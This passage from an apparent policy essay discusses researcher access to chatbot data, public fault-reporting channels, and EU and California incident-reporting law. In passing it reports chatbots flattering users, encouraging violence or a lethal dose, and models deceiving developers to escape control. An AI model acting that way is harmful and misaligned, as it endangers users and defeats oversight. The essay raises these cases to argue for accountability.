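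Anthropic could review the findings before publication for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information, and information that might help people break its rules. Otherwise the groups could publish whatever they liked, including results that embarrassed the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to descriptions of the method.

These are real freedoms, but Anthropic decided who received them. It chose groups it already knew and trusted, and its staff had the final say on what data to share. Marsh (2026), in *We Need Google Trends for AI*, describes such partnerships as "independence by permission", a phrase that came out of research with social media companies.

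Since the researchers couldn't read the conversations, they tried out their questions on the public WildChat collection. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when Anthropic applied them to its own data. Anthropic warns that its published accuracy figures come from questions about conversation topics. It had not tested how well the tool judges a user's emotions or the model's behaviour, which Oxford was asking about.

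### Data from people who agreed to share it

The AI Observatory does not need the companies' permission. Guo, in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, reports that researchers from Stanford, MIT and elsewhere built it by combining seven existing datasets of conversations that people had consented to share. Together the datasets contain 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models, from 2023 to 2025.

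Anka Reuel, who co-leads the project, says of the companies' own reports that "there is no independent source to corroborate" them. Her co-leader Shayne Longpre, who also led the work on the FLARE-AI form, adds that no single company's report gives a complete account. The companies' choices partly support this. Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, began with about a million conversations and kept only those about work, as an Anthropic employee explained in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). That is reasonable for a report on the economy, but the remaining conversations can't be used to study companionship. Marsh quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as conceding that in safety reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

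The Observatory has about a tenth as many conversations as a single sample in Anthropic's pilot. It has none from 2026, so researchers can't use it to find faults that developers introduced this year. Newer collections are much larger. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States shared a year of their ChatGPT conversations, up to June 2026, and the researchers have analysed 3.4 million of those conversations. *ShareChat* (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations from links that users had made public. But people who volunteer a year of chats, or publish one they are pleased with, probably differ from other users.

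It would help to examine the same question using both a company's sample and data from a panel of volunteers. If both show more flattery after the same update, the increase is unlikely to result from what the company or the volunteers chose to include. If the results differ, someone can investigate why.

At present, companies can decline researchers' requests for data on what people ask AI systems. Before three German state elections in 2024, Marsh and the research organisation AlgorithmWatch asked Microsoft, Google and OpenAI how often people's prompts had mentioned certain election terms. Microsoft supplied some counts, which rose from between 2,000 and 4,000 prompts per state in August to more than 6,000 in September. The researchers couldn't see the prompts themselves or refine their request after seeing the figures. They had modelled the request on an article of the EU's Digital Services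 Act that lets researchers demand internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but the article was not yet fully in operation. Marsh wants companies to publish regular, privacy-protected counts of what people ask, as Google Trends does for searches.

### Are people owed a way to object?

Dai and colleagues think that people affected by an AI system have a right to more than good statistics. Their argument starts from the consent of the governed, the idea that a government is legitimate only if its people can express their will and influence what it does. People must be able to object and withdraw their consent throughout a government's time in power, not only at elections.

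Projects that aim to make AI "democratic" mostly ask the public, before a model is released, what values it should have. Dai and colleagues argue that for AI to be democratic, people should also be able to raise problems together once the model is in use, and its makers should have to take those problems seriously. The main reason is that the people who deal with a system deserve to be heard, but its makers also can't know how it behaves without hearing from them.

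People seem to have the strongest claim to a hearing when they can't easily walk away. One objection is that a company isn't a government, and an unhappy customer can leave. That is fair for someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays, but much weaker for a loan applicant, who can't choose the bank's algorithm, or for Ilse's father, who may have to live with advice he never asked for. Someone who has confided in the same AI companion for two years can leave, but not easily.

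A more serious worry is that a reporting channel may make a company look accountable even if it has no duty to act on the reports and changes nothing. The channel may even reduce pressure on the company if people report privately instead of complaining in public. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, raise this concern about audits in which companies ask users to look for harmful behaviour. The company alone decides whether to act, and users may have given up other ways of making it do so. One practitioner the researchers interviewed feared that a company that ignored reports from its most marginalised users would be engaging in "ethics-washing".

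A reporting channel is closer to a petition than to an election, because voters can remove a government but reports don't bind anybody. Dai and colleagues accept that a developer may have no obligation to fix what the reports reveal.

If people are owed a hearing, someone must be required to answer their reports. The developer needn't make every change users request, since many reports are mistaken and users often want opposite things. But it should have to examine any serious pattern in the reports, decide what to do and give reasons that outsiders can check. Contributors should also stay free to publish their own reports.

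### How reports lead to action

A duty to answer isn't enough if it covers only individual reports. When someone complains about a bank to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the bureau forwards the complaint and the bank has to respond. Suppose 400 customers complain about the same wrongful fee. The bank could refund all 400, close their cases and keep charging the fee to thousands of customers who never complained.

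Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from patterns in these complaints, although academics have found worrying trends in them. They may be underestimating the system's influence, because the bureau says complaints help it decide what to investigate, which would be hard to see from outside. Still, VAERS is a useful contrast, because its staff can act on a pattern without settling anyone's case. A pool of chatbot reports needs both approaches, because Ilse needs an answer about her father and other carers need someone to notice that 240 people have had the same trouble.

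A pattern in the reports is much more likely to lead to action if the administrator decides in advance what counts as a pattern and who will respond. A company that sets the threshold after seeing the reports can set it high enough to avoid acting. The administrator could, for example, commit to comparing the old and new versions within two days of a statistical alarm, and name a manager who must decide within a week whether to withdraw the update.

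Even then, the staff who read the reports have to persuade their colleagues. Deng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies who had involved users in testing AI for harmful behaviour. All 12 said they needed clear figures to convince managers. When one could offer only "a complex story", a product manager said this was "distracting and counterproductive". These practitioners may not be typical, because they were keen on this work, all lived in the US, and were interviewed before most of today's chatbots existed.

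But five practitioners also collected users' own words to persuade colleagues, and one had found that bad experiences moved business owners far more than graphs did. So an administrator would do well to send a developer one or two detailed cases along with the count, if the contributors agree.

Eight of the 12 said that companies listen to some users more than others. One called this "yelling power" and expected a complaint from a large group of researchers at a major institute to take priority over the same complaint from a single community-college user. Another said that data scientists wanted large-scale evidence before they would approve research with marginalised communities, but the company had none because it had never thought of these people as users. A threshold based only on the total number of reports would also disadvantage marginalised communities. It is fairer to consider how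 severe the harm is and how often it happens within each group.

Six practitioners worried about bad publicity. One had seen users look for the worst output a model could produce and post it on social media, and another said that users' reports would be extremely useful "if it only goes to us". Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from computer security, where an expert reports a weakness privately and publishes it if the company hasn't fixed it by a deadline. This gives the company time to fix the problem and a reason not to delay. The deadline should be shorter for more dangerous problems. Three months might be reasonable for fixing a verbal tic, but it would be too long if a model were telling people to stop taking their medication.

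### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act lets anyone who has grounds to think that a company has broken the Act complain to a national market surveillance authority. The authority must consider complaints in its work, but the Act doesn't guarantee complainants a remedy. A chatbot can flatter people without clearly breaking any of the Act's rules. Separate protections against retaliation cover people who learn of a breach through their work, such as a developer's employees.

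The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to someone's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses loan applicants, have a similar duty and must normally report within 15 days, though the EU has moved to postpone its rules for these systems. A company may first hear of an incident from a user's report, but these duties don't require it to answer ordinary complaints.

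California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more explicit about reports from the public. The state's Office of Emergency Services must provide a way for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must review developers' reports, but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

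The definition is also narrow. It covers deaths or injuries that result from a stolen model or from loss of control over one, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer to escape control. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Brooks's month of delusion wouldn't qualify, and neither would a fault that did moderate harm to 10,000 carers one at a time. For faults like these, a duty to examine patterns and give reasons would have to come from a new law or from the developer's own commitments.

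### What a developer may use reports for

A developer may clearly use Ilse's report to fix the flattery, but whether it may use reports for product tuning is harder to judge. The team that makes the chatbot less flattering could also study reports from lonely users to learn what keeps them talking. An administrator could allow changes that correct the reported fault but forbid the developer from judging them by whether people use the product more, since GPT-4o's flattering update also did well on that measure.

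The developer needs Ilse's separate permission to train a model on her conversation, and should be cautious even if she gives it. The model may learn to answer her question soberly but go on flattering everyone else. If the developer then uses the same conversation as a test, the model will pass. The administrator should keep some reports out of training so that they can be used to test whether a repair works for other people too.

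Developers shouldn't use the reports for marketing. A company that learns from a report that a user's father is ill shouldn't use that information to sell the user a stairlift. Nor should it advertise a fall in the number of reports as proof that its model is safer, because people may have stopped reporting.

Referral to the police is the most difficult case. Suppose a man reports that a chatbot encouraged his plan to attack a colleague. If the danger seems serious and imminent, the administrator may have to warn someone, and a person rather than a program should make that decision. But if the administrator tells the police about every sign of a crime, people who take illegal drugs won't report a chatbot that recommends a lethal dose, and the chatbot's fault will remain. An administrator can make exceptions to its promise of confidentiality, as NASA does, but it should keep them few and explain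 them before anyone submits a report.

Companies can also use research findings for enforcement. When summaries from Anthropic's pilot revealed violations of its rules, the company passed the aggregated data to its misuse team. Those summaries don't name anyone, and a company can hardly ignore signs of serious abuse. But people in a random sample don't know they are in it, so the company should state publicly that it may use its research for enforcement.

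All these limits are hard to enforce if the developer holds the only record. When Ilse submits her report, the developer could receive the conversation to start on a repair, while an outside body receives only the date, the type of fault and a code. The outside body could count the reports, publish the totals and ask the developer what it has done about them. If the answer looked wrong, the outside body could use the code to leave Ilse a message on the reports page, asking for permission to read the conversation.
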